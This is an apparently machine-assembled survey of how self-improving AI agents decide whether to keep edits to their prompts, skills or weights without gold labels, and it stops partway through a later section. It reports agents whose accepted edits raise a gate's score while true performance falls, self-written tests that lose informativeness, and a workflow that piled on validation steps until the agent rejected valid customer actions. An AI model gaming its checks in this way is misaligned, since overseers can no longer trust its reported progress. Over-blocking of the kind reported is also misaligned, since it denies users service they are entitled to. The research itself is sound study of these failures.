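# Reference-free evaluation of self-improving agents: can updates be accepted without gold labels?

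## What does a self-improving agent change, and who decides whether a change is kept?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database or a web browser, reads the results and chooses its next action. A self-improving agent also uses its experience to make lasting changes to itself. It might rewrite its instructions after a run of failures, save a procedure that worked, or produce training data for its own model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) count only lasting changes in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. An agent that keeps track of a conversation only until it ends has adapted, but it doesn't qualify because the change doesn't outlast the task.

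Older systems decided which changes to keep in very different ways. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules and relied on its user to read the results and remove bad rules by hand. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, changes its code only once it has proved that the change will raise its expected future reward. Nobody has proofs of that kind for a paragraph of instructions to a language model, and having a person read every edit loses much of the benefit of automation. So most current systems compare the new version with the old one on tasks with known answers.

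A deployed agent rarely has such tasks, and research has focused more on proposing changes than on choosing among them. *SAGE* (2026), a study of agents that edit a written document of skills, calls the acceptance step an overlooked bottleneck.

### The weights and the harness

Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Σ is everything editable around the model: its prompts, its memory, its tools and the control logic that connects them. They call Σ the scaffold, and many other researchers call it the harness. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture.

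Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness^2*, divide the harness more finely. Their agent can edit eight components:

- the system prompt, which the model reads at every call
- guardrails, the constraints that hold on every task
- memory of durable facts
- skills, which are procedures the model loads only when it needs them
- guidance on how to use each tool
- scripts
- subagents, helpers that work in a separate context and return only a result
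- a plugin, which runs code between the model's tool calls and so can enforce a behaviour where a prompt could only request it

Each component is a file, so every change shows up as a difference between two texts.

Weight updates are slower and more expensive, and they change the agent's behaviour broadly. Harness updates are quicker and usually easier to reverse, since the operator can restore the old file. But reversing either kind of update depends on someone having kept the old version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) points out that a team that fine-tunes a model in place and saves no copy can only go back by making another change and approving that one too.

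People say "training" whether or not the model's weights change, so training time is best read as the time during which the cycle of changes runs. An agent can therefore "train without labels" while its model stays unchanged.

### One night at a support desk

A retailer might have a support agent that answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. The model is fixed, but every night an automated process revises the agent's instructions using the day's conversations, which nobody has marked right or wrong.

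During the day the agent works under its current instructions, called the incumbent. The system stores a trace of each conversation: the messages, the tool calls and what the order database returned. At night a language model, called the proposer, reads the traces. It finds that the agent cancelled several orders without checking which one the customer meant, and drafts a new instruction to read the order back and wait for the customer to confirm. The instructions with that line added are the candidate. The system then runs both versions on a batch of test conversations, perhaps with a simulated customer, and scores them. It applies a rule, called the gate, to the scores to decide whether to accept the candidate. If the candidate is accepted, it replaces the incumbent in the morning; otherwise the system discards it, and the next night starts from the old instructions. This cycle is called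 the improvement loop.

This is close to existing practice. Wang and Qi describe a platform that collects traces, classifies the failures and maps each one to a change in the prompt, a tool definition, a skill or the weights. It then evaluates the result and either promotes the change or stops. Their running example is an airline agent that cancels bookings without asking. The loop adds an instruction to confirm first, a language model approves the edit, and the edit goes live even though no human wrote it.

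Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, give the loop a compact notation. Let u(x, s) be the score, between 0 and 1, of output s on task x. Let J be an agent's average score over all the tasks it might meet and over the randomness of its own runs. The quantity that matters for an update is

Δ = J(candidate) − J(incumbent).

The gate outputs A = 1 to replace the incumbent with the candidate, or A = 0 to keep the incumbent. A false accept is A = 1 when Δ is negative, and a false reject is A = 0 when Δ is positive. Nobody observes Δ directly, so the common "greedy" gate estimates it from a fixed set of validation tasks and accepts the candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent.

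In a false accept at the support desk, the gate might keep a new line that reads sensibly, but many customers close the chat without answering the confirmation question and then receive parcels they had tried to cancel. The same edit could also cause a regression, a loss on work the incumbent handled. For example, the agent might start asking for confirmation before simple refunds, stalling refunds that used to go through. In a false reject, the line would have prevented wrong cancellations, but the gate rejected it because the test conversations got longer.

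*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate guaranteed to finish can ensure both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. The proof of this general result relies on self-referential constructions that a retailer is unlikely to meet, and it does not show how often a practical gate goes wrong.

The more immediate difficulty is determining u, the worth of an output. Gao and colleagues run their experiments on benchmarks of questions and programming problems, which come with answers or tests. The retailer has thousands of outputs but no values of u for them.

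### Four places where a gold label can enter

A gold label is a trusted record of the correct answer or outcome for a task, or a trusted check that serves the same purpose. For a cancellation request, it could be the correct final state of the order database, recorded by someone who knows the company's policy.

Logs contain many things that resemble gold labels. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) describe a support system at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre. They report that a ticket's "complete" flag does not reliably mean the problem was resolved, so their system reclassifies every ticket from its content. A retailer's "resolved" button may be unreliable too.

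Gold labels can enter the loop through feedback to the proposer. If a supervisor marks fifty of the day's conversations and the proposer reads the marks, the labels influence which edits it proposes, even if no later step uses them. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) has a separate model inspect every edit for failed queries and their correct answers copied directly into the harness files, a check that would have little purpose if the answers could not reach the edits.

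A system can also use labels to decide whether to keep a change without showing them to the proposer. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model fixed, reruns each candidate harness under the same benchmark protocol and accepts only edits that pass a rule against regressions. Its stated limitations include dependence on the quality of the verifier's outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues use labels both to prompt changes and to select them. Domain experts correct the system's diagnoses of failed support conversations and write down their reasons, and this feedback prompts the changes. The researchers then use a frozen set of expert judgments from separate sessions to decide which changes to keep. The diagnostic pipeline around the assistant improved, agreeing with a frozen three-expert reference on 123 of 150 conversation turns, up from 108. Staff must approve every change that would reach users, and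 no update to the assistant's knowledge had yet passed that review.

The choice of when to stop, or which version to ship, is easier to overlook. If the retailer runs its loop for thirty nights without labels, then scores all thirty versions on labeled conversations and ships the best, it has still used labels to choose the agent that customers meet.

A milder case appears in *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which is unusually careful elsewhere. Its loop strips reference answers, tests and rubrics from its data and aborts if any remain, but the people who chose which results to present had access to test labels. On a benchmark of calendar tools, they evaluated five configurations of their method on the same 43 test tasks, and their main comparison reports the last of the five, which also scored highest. It reached 80.8%, against an average of 77.1% for the five and 71.9% for the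 agent with no edits. The choice of configuration affects the size of the gain, which is 8.9 points for the reported configuration and 5.2 for the average. It does not affect the ranking, because all five beat every competing method. The paper discloses all this, and none of it contradicts the claim about the loop.

That leaves the final report, which gives the finished agent's score on labelled tasks. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) follows the same daily schedule as the support desk. At night, the agent found, tuned and confirmed its edit on practice tasks. The next day's test used tasks that had not appeared on any night, and its measures were fixed in advance. The edited agent completed 45.2% of the tasks and the unchanged agent 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). Such a test is good evidence that the edit helped, but it doesn't show whether labels guided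 the night's work.

A method described as using "no labels in training" may propose changes without labels but use them at the gate, or use them only to choose between versions. Xu and colleagues count as labels any outside feedback on correctness that a method uses to improve, before or during deployment, and exclude labels used only for evaluation. By this definition, 23 of the 28 methods they compare use labels, and their own does not. They add that a method that uses no labels during deployment may still have used them beforehand. MemoHarness, one of the methods they compare, builds a bank of experience through a labelled search and later draws on it to adapt to individual cases.

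### Working without a reference

A reference-free process uses no gold label, hidden test or official rubric. Zhang and colleagues apply the term only to the adaptation loop and stress that it does not mean "learning from zero supervision". Their loop uses the task prompts, the public descriptions of the tools, the agent's traces, the observable state of its test environment, and a language model's verdicts on individual requirements. The retailer has equivalent information in its customers' messages, refund policy, tool definitions and database log. None of these sources records the right outcome of a particular conversation.

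Two kinds of scorer recur in this literature. A verifier has access to the gold label or to a trusted executable test. At the support desk, it would check whether the order database after the conversation matches the recorded correct state. A judge is a language model that reads the conversation, or two versions of it, and gives a score or a preference without access to the gold label.

Usage varies. Wang and Qi call both of them verifiers and rate each by its correlation with a trusted reference, where 1 is perfect agreement and a scorer that approves everything gets 0. Their judge scored 0.70 on 80 airline conversations, but these covered only 20 distinct tasks, and the interval for the score runs from 0.36 to 1.00.

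Measuring a judge this way requires labels. Suppose the retailer pays an experienced employee to label 200 old conversations. The retailer could use those labels in three ways.

| Use of the 200 marked conversations | When | What the result may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | Before the first night | How far the retailer trusts the judge or another substitute |
| Audit set | On any night with a candidate | Whether the candidate replaces the incumbent |
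| Read-only evaluation | After the loop has fixed its versions | What the retailer knows and reports about the agent |

The conversations could be identical in all three rows. An audit set stays hidden from the agent, but it still uses gold labels to accept or reject updates, so a loop that uses one is not reference-free. A read-only evaluation does not affect which changes are proposed or accepted, when the loop stops, or which version is chosen. It becomes part of the loop if a poor result leads the retailer to roll back to last week's instructions.

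### The exact question

Can an improvement loop propose changes, accept or reject them, decide when to stop, and choose which version to ship without using gold labels? Gold labels would be used only in a final evaluation that influences none of these steps.

A reference-free gate is useful only if the updates it accepts prove better when they are later scored against gold labels, and by enough to justify running the loop. Doing without labels doesn't make a gate useful, since a gate that accepts candidates at random does without them too.

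The calibration set makes it less clear whether the loop avoids labels. A retailer that tests its judge on 200 marked conversations and then runs the loop for a year uses no labels in its nightly decisions, but each decision relies on a measurement that required them. One could call that avoiding labels or collecting them in advance. Either way, the employee does far less work, marking 200 conversations once instead of a fresh batch every night. But the retailer takes on a new risk that the judge it tested in January will no longer be reliable on conversations in June.

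## Why do most systems use gold labels while they improve?

Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared rely on labels, partly for convenience, since researchers build these systems on benchmarks that already include answers. The labels also help to locate the fault in a failed run, rank rival versions, find what an edit has broken, and determine when more edits have stopped helping. A team that wants to avoid labels needs another way to do each of these jobs, and some substitutes are much easier to find than others.

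### What the gates compare

The easiest alternative to a labelled test is to read a proposed instruction and keep it if it makes sense. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave models skill documents for several kinds of task, and its results suggest that this approach is unreliable. An expert-written document lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, from 73.1% to 56.7%. A document that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt lowered GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, from 50.0% to 20.4%. Presumably both documents looked reasonable when they were written.

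SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues' own system, edits a skill document while the model stays fixed. At each step, the model attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default. A second model reads the scored traces and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. A greedy gate then runs the edited skill on a separate set of labelled selection tasks, D, and keeps the edit only if the average score on D rises. Yang and colleagues include this test because "plausible textual diagnoses can still hurt the actual target model". With GPT-5.5 in direct chat, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% with no skill to 82.3%, measured on test tasks not used for training or selection.

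SkillOpt uses labels at all four entry points. The training traces include a verifier's feedback, so labels shape the proposals. Selection scores determine which edits pass and which skill the system exports, and the reported results use test labels. The selection labels also reach the proposer indirectly, because SkillOpt records each rejected edit with the score drop it caused and shows that record to the proposer in later steps of the same pass through the data. Without the record, scores fell by 1.6 points on SearchQA, 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench and 2.4 on LiveMathematicianBench.

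*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single current one. The optimizer runs one prompt from the pool on a small labelled batch and collects scores and written feedback, such as a compiler error or a failed rubric item. A model then rewrites the prompt. The new version must beat its parent's average on the same batch; *AdaGEPA* (2026), which presents a later variant, describes this comparison as strict. If the new prompt passes, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. GEPA, too, uses labels at all four points.

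The batch test is weaker evidence than SkillOpt's because it reuses the tasks whose feedback produced the edit. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a comparison of such optimizers, contrasts this test with A-Evolve, which filters edits on different task evidence. Results on reused tasks can overstate an edit's benefit. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) found 21 evolved skills that improved performance on their training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 kept all of the gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

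*HarnessEvolve* edits the whole harness and also tests twice. It accepts a candidate if

- accuracy on the current batch changes by at least δ, and
- accuracy on each of the last two batches falls by no more than ε.

The experiments set δ to 0 and ε to 0.025. With 40 tasks in a batch, ε allows the loss of one task. With δ at 0, an edit can pass without improving the current batch, although the paper describes the rule as requiring an improvement. The second test makes up for some of this leniency. At the end of each pass through the training data, the system scores every accepted version on a validation set and continues from the best one.

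Before these tests, *HarnessEvolve* screens each edit for copied answers and limits how many worked examples an edit may add. Removing these checks lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 80.1% on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, an in-house telecoms benchmark.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that modifies a coding agent's own source code, also depends on benchmark results. It uses them to select among versions of the code, in place of the proofs used by the original Gödel machine. These results count as gold labels because they come from trusted tests attached to the tasks.

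### Locating the fault

A mark of "wrong" doesn't show which step caused the failure. *HarnessEvolve* uses the correct answer to look for that step. Before the loop starts, the agent receives each training question with its answer and has up to five attempts to produce a full path from one to the other. A separate model rejects paths that only restate the answer. When the agent later fails the same question without the answer, the proposer compares the two paths and looks for the first step where they differ. At the support desk, the reference path might look up the customer's open orders before cancelling anything, while the failed path cancels the most recent order straight away.

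Without these reference paths, accuracy on CloudCoreNetwork-QA fell from 86.9% to 57.8%, even though the gate kept its labels. The unedited agent scored 43.4%, so the labelled gate and the knowledge of which runs had failed together added about 14 points, and the reference paths added another 29. These figures come from one model on one benchmark, so the exact split may not carry over, but any gate can only choose among the edits it receives, however good its labels are.

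An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests the same. They kept SkillOpt's selection set fixed and varied the number of training tasks available to the proposer. Going from a single example to the full training set raised the SpreadsheetBench score from 47.5% to 78.0% and the LiveMathematicianBench score from 59.1% to 70.5%. The SearchQA score rose by only three points. Shrinking the training set removes tasks as well as their labels, so the experiment can't isolate what the labels contribute.

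*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. ACE builds up a document of lessons for a model to read. One component reflects on past attempts to extract lessons, and another adds them to the document. The paper tests ACE with and without giving the reflecting component the correct answers. In the offline runs, ACE learned from training tasks before the test, while in the online runs it kept adding lessons as it worked through the test tasks.

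| Benchmark and setting | No adaptation | ACE with labels | ACE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula, offline | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER, offline | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula, online | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER, online | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

In AppWorld, the agent writes code that operates simulated applications such as email and a file system. If the code fails, the environment returns an error that ACE can learn from. ACE improved by 17 points with gold labels and still improved by 14.8 without them.

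In FiNER, the model tags items in financial filings with one of 139 types. A wrong tag produces no error message, and without labels nearly all of the offline gain disappeared. In the online setting, the model did worse than if it had learned nothing. *Agentic Context Engineering* attributes this kind of decline to the lack of reliable feedback, which lets misleading lessons accumulate in the document.

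Formula fits this explanation less well. Its tasks are financial calculations, again with no feedback from an environment when an answer is wrong. Yet ACE kept most of its gain without labels, and in the online setting it did slightly better without them than with them. Perhaps a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a choice between two similar tags, but the comparison doesn't test that.

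The ACE results concern feedback to the proposer, so they don't show how well a gate would work without labels. Execution feedback also misses some mistakes. The order system returns an error if the support agent sends a malformed cancellation request, but if the agent sends a valid request for the wrong order, the system cancels that order and reports success.

### Ranking the versions

Some of these systems use more labelled tasks to rank candidate updates than to learn. On ALFWorld, SkillOpt had 39 training tasks and 140 selection tasks. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of GEPA's runs go to validation, where the scores are used only to choose among prompts. Excluding validation, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs to reach its best result. A good substitute for labels would therefore save the most labelling at the ranking step.

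GEPA, however, uses scores for each task, which a judge that only picked the better version overall could not supply. It chooses the next prompt to edit from those that score best on at least one task, favouring those that score best on many. With the Qwen3 8B model, this strategy gained 12.4 points on average over four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always editing the prompt with the highest average score.

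Piao and colleagues offer some evidence that a judge could do part of the job. They had a language model read finished skills, and it ranked 86% of pairs in the same order as the test results. But it predicted the effect of a single edit poorly, and they conclude that edits still have to be run. This is a problem for the support desk, where the nightly decision is nearly always about a single edit. Even after an edit is run, something must score the conversations.

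Selecting updates is a weak point even in systems that receive feedback on their results. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested self-improving agents on simulated trading tasks. The agents produced candidate updates with substantial gains on held-out tasks, but the updates they selected had smaller gains.

### Catching regressions

An average score over labelled tasks can hide regressions on individual tasks. *SAGE* counts w wins, which only the candidate solves, and ℓ losses, which only the incumbent solves. The average changes by (w − ℓ)/|D|, where |D| is the number of selection tasks. SkillOpt's gate therefore accepts any edit with more wins than losses, even a new instruction that fixes 21 conversations and breaks 20.

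*SAGE* found that edits accepted under this gate broke between 2.5% (ALFWorld) and 42.8% (OfficeQA) of already solved tasks across its benchmarks. The labels needed to catch these losses were available, but the gate used only their average, which hid the losses.

Comparing versions task by task helps. *SkillSpec* (2026) runs the candidate and current skill on the same validation tasks and commits an update only if repeated runs confirm the gain. *HarnessEvolve* reruns recent batches for a similar reason. Either check protects only the tasks it reruns, so an agent may still lose a skill that those tasks don't test. Lin and colleagues first let agents learn one kind of trading task, then gave them three updates on unrelated kinds. They compared nine methods with an agent that never updated. Only SkillOpt lost more of the original skill on average than that agent did.

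This looks the hardest of the four jobs to do without labels, because an unlabelled log doesn't record which of yesterday's answers were right. If the retailer flagged every conversation in which the candidate acts differently from the incumbent, it would flag corrections as well as new mistakes, and somebody would still have to tell them apart.

### Deciding when to stop

Deciding when to stop is the easiest use of gold labels to replace. GEPA stops when it has used up its budget of runs, and SkillOpt makes four passes through its training data by default, so neither needs labels for this. *HarnessEvolve* does use them. It ends a pass after its performance gate rejects ten updates in a row, and it ends the whole loop after five passes without a rise in validation accuracy, or after twenty passes in total. A fixed budget could replace these rules but would waste some computation.

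Labels are harder to replace when choosing which version to return. All three systems use validation scores for this choice, and a fixed end date would not change that. A retailer could avoid using labels here by committing in advance to ship whichever version is the incumbent on the last night, but the quality of that version would then depend entirely on the gate.

### Expert labels in a deployed system

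AskALCF, the support system at Argonne, has no benchmark, so experts provide its labels. Its diagnostic pipeline assigns each conversation turn to a cause, such as missing documentation, a failed search, a bad prompt or a broken tool, so that the right team can fix the problem.

Three domain scientists labelled the turns and a fourth resolved their disagreements, but about two-thirds of the 150 turns received only one expert's label. The experts also located the faults by writing down their reasons, which Jiang and colleagues consider essential because a corrected label shows that a diagnosis was wrong, while the explanation suggests which rule or instruction to change.

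Every proposed change had to come with a list, made in advance, of the turns it should correct and the control turns it should leave alone. Reviewers accepted a change only if the first group improved and the second stayed stable. Three of the twelve proposed changes passed. Four other runs were used as reference points, including one with an edit that did not change the meaning. In two repeats, that edit still altered 9 and 11 of 171 diagnoses. Only two diagnoses were altered both times.

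Jiang and colleagues kept 52 of the labelled turns for evaluation, and agreement on those rose from 35 turns to 40. At the rate seen with the neutral edit, about three of the 52 diagnoses would change for no reason, some for better and some for worse. The gain of five is encouraging but small compared with that noise. The 52 turns may also have influenced one decision. The researchers say they did not use them to select changes, but they also report reverting a revision when "evaluation agreement" fell from 72% to 66%.

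One of Jiang and colleagues' measures, the share of turns that the pipeline could not assign to any cause, needed no expert labels. Over 2,174 turns, this share fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. A pipeline could achieve the same drop by assigning causes at random, so they limit their claim about accuracy to the 150 labelled turns.

The team does not report how many hours the experts spent. It used the same labels to test every change, which spread the experts' effort over many tests, but reusing one set many times risks overfitting to it.

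| System | What changes | What the gate requires | Where labels enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | A skill document | A higher average on labelled selection tasks | Proposals, gate, choice of version, final report |
| GEPA | Prompts | A higher average than the parent on a labelled batch | Proposals, gate, choice of version, final report |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Benchmark results select among versions | Choice among versions |
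| HarnessEvolve | The whole harness | No leaked answers, no loss on the current batch, at most one task lost on each recent batch | Proposals, gate, stopping, choice of version, final report |
| AskALCF | Rules and prompts of the diagnostic pipeline | Named turns improve and control turns stay stable, judged against expert labels | Proposals, gate, final report |

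## What goes wrong when no outside evidence checks the updates?

Suppose the retailer takes the labels out of its nightly gate. The gate can still use the text of the new instruction, the day's conversations, the database log and perhaps some tests the agent wrote for itself. How well it can decide depends on how much this evidence differs between good and harmful edits. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the gate's errors from this difference.

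### A limit on any gate's accuracy

Let P₊ be the probability distribution of everything the gate can observe when the candidate is sound, meaning at least as good as the incumbent. Let P₋ be the distribution when the candidate is worse. If α is the probability that the gate rejects a sound candidate, and β the probability that it accepts a worse one, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the evidence can separate sound candidates from worse ones. Any yes-or-no question about the evidence, such as whether the test conversations got shorter, may get a yes more often for one group than for the other. TV is the largest such difference that any question can produce. It ranges from 0, if both groups leave identical evidence, to 1, if some question always tells them apart.

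The bound follows because a gate is a yes-or-no test of the evidence. It rejects sound candidates with probability α and worse ones with probability 1 − β. The gap between these probabilities cannot exceed TV, the largest gap any such test can achieve, so 1 − β − α ≤ TV, and rearranging gives the bound. Adding a coin toss to the gate does not help, since the coin's odds are the same whether the edit is good or bad.

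At a distance of 0.3, the rate of rejecting sound edits and the rate of accepting harmful ones must sum to at least 0.7, so at least one of them is 0.35 or higher. One gate might reject 20% of sound edits and accept 50% of harmful ones, while a stricter gate might reject 50% and accept 20%. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. For a gate that accepts everything, the two rates sum to 1.

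The damage also depends on how many candidates are bad. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had an agent rewrite its skill after single ALFWorld tasks and scored 1,137 rewrites on private labelled tasks. Of these, 42.2% scored below the version they came from, though some of those drops are probably noise. If the same share of the retailer's edits were harmful, a gate that rejected 20% of sound edits and accepted 50% of harmful ones would pass about 46 sound and 21 harmful edits out of every 100. Nearly a third of the accepted edits would make the agent worse, compared with 42% without a gate.

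Evidence from inside the loop can still be useful despite the bound. If an edit causes every tool call to fail, the failures will appear in the log, and no label is needed. Extra labels don't always help, either. Five hundred more labelled refund conversations would do little to distinguish a good cancellation rule from a bad one. The bound also assumes the evidence is fixed, but an agent that writes its own tests can make them less informative over time, as happened in Guo, Cao and colleagues' Atari experiments.

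*When Updating Stops Being Learning* makes a related argument about a model that trains on its own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) treats the weights after round t, θₜ, as a random variable and measures how much they reveal about a target capability X. This quantity is the mutual information I(θₜ; X). If neither the generation of training data nor the training itself uses any other signal about X, then

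I(θₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(θₜ; X).

By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about something outside it, so each round preserves what the model had or loses some. This assumes that nothing enters the loop from outside, so new data or a trusted check can add information. The inequality limits information rather than performance. A model may know things that it fails to use, and a closed loop could still raise its score by getting it to use them.

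A closed loop can also appear to be working when it is barely improving. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), closed self-training stayed perfectly consistent with all the evidence it had accepted, while its accuracy on an external measure barely changed. Two loops that received independent observations were also perfectly consistent, but they finished 45 and 46 percentage points more accurate. Consistency therefore couldn't distinguish the loops that improved from the one that barely did. Moser and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, accepted updates can raise the gate's bounded score in every round while the true score falls.

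### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested the extreme case. They gave six models expert-written skills, each with a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. The models saw no tasks, results or verdicts. For thirty rounds, every rewrite replaced the previous version without an acceptance check.

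The researchers then ran agents with the original skills and with the versions from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 30. Each model used the skills it had rewritten itself, so it could have tailored them to its own use. SkillsBench supplied 87 multi-step tasks, from data analysis to office work. The models also answered 760 reasoning questions from LogicBench and 1,100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench, each in one step with the skill in the prompt. Automatic checks against known outcomes scored the results, and none of the scores reached the rewriting models.

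The table gives the change from the original skill in percentage points.

| Model | SkillsBench, round 1 | SkillsBench, round 30 | LogicBench, round 30 | MedCalc-Bench, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −11.5 | −23.0 | −19.5 | −3.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | −8.0 | −12.6 | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | +2.3 | −11.5 | −12.5 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −9.2 | −17.2 | −11.1 | −10.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −2.3 | −12.6 | −6.9 | −17.4 |
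| Qwen3.8-Flash | −13.8 | −10.3 | −22.4 | −13.0 |
| Average | −7.1 | −14.6 | −14.7 | −11.1 |

On SkillsBench, the average loss reached 10.9 points by round 5, and about half of it came with the first rewrite. On LogicBench, after thirty rewrites of the skills, the models scored 71.4% on average, the same as with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, they scored 78.7%, below the 81.1% they scored without one.

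Individual cells in the table are less reliable than the averages. MiMo's gain after one rewrite is two tasks out of 87. When Guo, Chen and colleagues repeated the SkillsBench evaluation sixteen times with GPT-5.6-Luna, the score with the original skill had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The round-30 skills did worse in all sixteen evaluations, but by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 23.0 points in the table's single run.

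The rewrites mostly removed material that only the expert had supplied. To measure this, the researchers first asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code, and used a language model to check which items appeared in those ten. After thirty rounds, the models had kept 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of their own versions, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The texts as a whole had also become more like what the model would have written unaided.

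Restoring the lost items tested more directly whether their removal caused the decline. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. Restoring only the lost items that the model never wrote unaided raised it to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1%.

A smaller experiment resembles the retailer's situation. Two of the models rewrote the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, then served customers under them. After thirty rounds, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost rules that the models never wrote on their own raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, respectively, while restoring the other lost rules did not help. A model can write a plausible refund policy, but it can't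 guess a particular company's refund deadline.

Neither restoration returned the agents to their starting performance, so the rewritten policies probably contained other harmful changes. Having a different model edit the policy might not help much. On SkillsBench, 82% of the items that one model never wrote unaided were also missing from all ten of another model's versions, compared with the 48% expected if the two sets were unrelated.

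These experiments withheld even the unlabelled evidence that the retailer has, so they don't predict how fast its agent would decline. Some outside information reduced the damage. The GPT models could search the web while rewriting, and turning search off for GPT-5.6-Luna increased its loss on MedCalc-Bench from 4.3 to 7.0 points.

The same study also has an example of improvement without feedback. The researchers marked the items in the expert's skill that a model never wrote unaided, left the wording unchanged, and added an instruction to follow the marked items closely. Pass rates on SkillsBench rose for all six models, by 1.1 to 12.6 points, with an average of 4.8. The smallest gain amounts to a single task. The marked skill contained no new knowledge about the tasks, so the agents seem to have made better use of what was already there.

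Accepting every update doesn't always lead to decline. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, the agent succeeded on 36.7% of tasks with no skill document and 45.5% when it accepted every rewrite of one. A selector trained on labelled comparisons before deployment raised this to 56.5%. Their loop differed from the feedback-free one in two ways that probably matter. The model writing the skill document was told whether each task had succeeded, and it started from an empty document, so there was no expert knowledge to lose.

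### Three causes of decline

A score can fall because the agent lacks information about quality, loses old behaviour, or builds later updates on earlier errors. At least the first two problems affected the feedback-free rewrites, since the models had no evidence about which changes helped and deleted rules that had been working. A remedy for one problem may not fix the others.

| Cause | How it might look at the support desk | What could prevent it |
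|---|---|---|
| No information about quality | The gate can't tell a good cancellation rule from a bad one | Evidence that differs between good and bad edits |
| Loss of old behaviour | A better cancellation rule displaces a refund rule that worked | Tests on old tasks, or limits on what an edit may remove |
| Inherited errors | The proposer copies a wrong refund deadline into later procedures | Finding the error before later edits draw on it |

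### Losing old behaviour despite feedback

If the retailer's agent spends June learning to handle delivery complaints and loses the rules for Christmas returns, that month's results won't show the loss.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define this kind of loss precisely. Let R be the state of the agent, whether that means its workflow, skills, memory or weights, and let L_old(R) be its average loss on the kinds of task it met before stage t. "Capability erosion" occurs at stage t if

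L_old(Rₜ) > L_old(Rₜ₋₁).

The agent may have improved on the new tasks in the meantime. For weight updates, Yu and colleagues also estimate the damage. If the old weights were at a minimum of the old loss, a small training step of size η on the new tasks raises that loss by about (η²/2) gᵀHg, where g is the gradient of the new loss and H describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the update as well as its size. The formula doesn't apply directly to text instructions, but the harm from editing them also depends on more than the size of the edit. For example, changing one number in a refund rule can do more harm than rewriting a page of greetings.

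In an experiment on τ²-bench, an agent began with a workflow suited to simple customer-service tasks, and a model then revised the workflow in response to failures on complex ones. The model kept adding validation steps. Each step was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they made the agent reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual and give up on conversations it could have resolved.

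A second version of the loop used the same feedback and number of revisions, but also reminded the model of the original workflow's main objectives, output constraints and ways of avoiding failure. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, this version finished with 52.8% on simple tasks and 33.4% on complex ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% for the loop without reminders. The reminders came from the original workflow, so the retailer could write similar ones without labels.

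The evidence is weaker for other parts of an agent. Similar protections improved final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points when the agent updated its skills and by 0.1 to 1.4 points when it updated its weights. The protected version scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but several of the differences are too small to mean much on their own.

### Errors that later updates inherit

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent operates a command-line shell and an automatic checker grades the result. After each round, a model wrote short skills from the agent's traces and added them to a pool. The agent had the whole pool in its context during the next round. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

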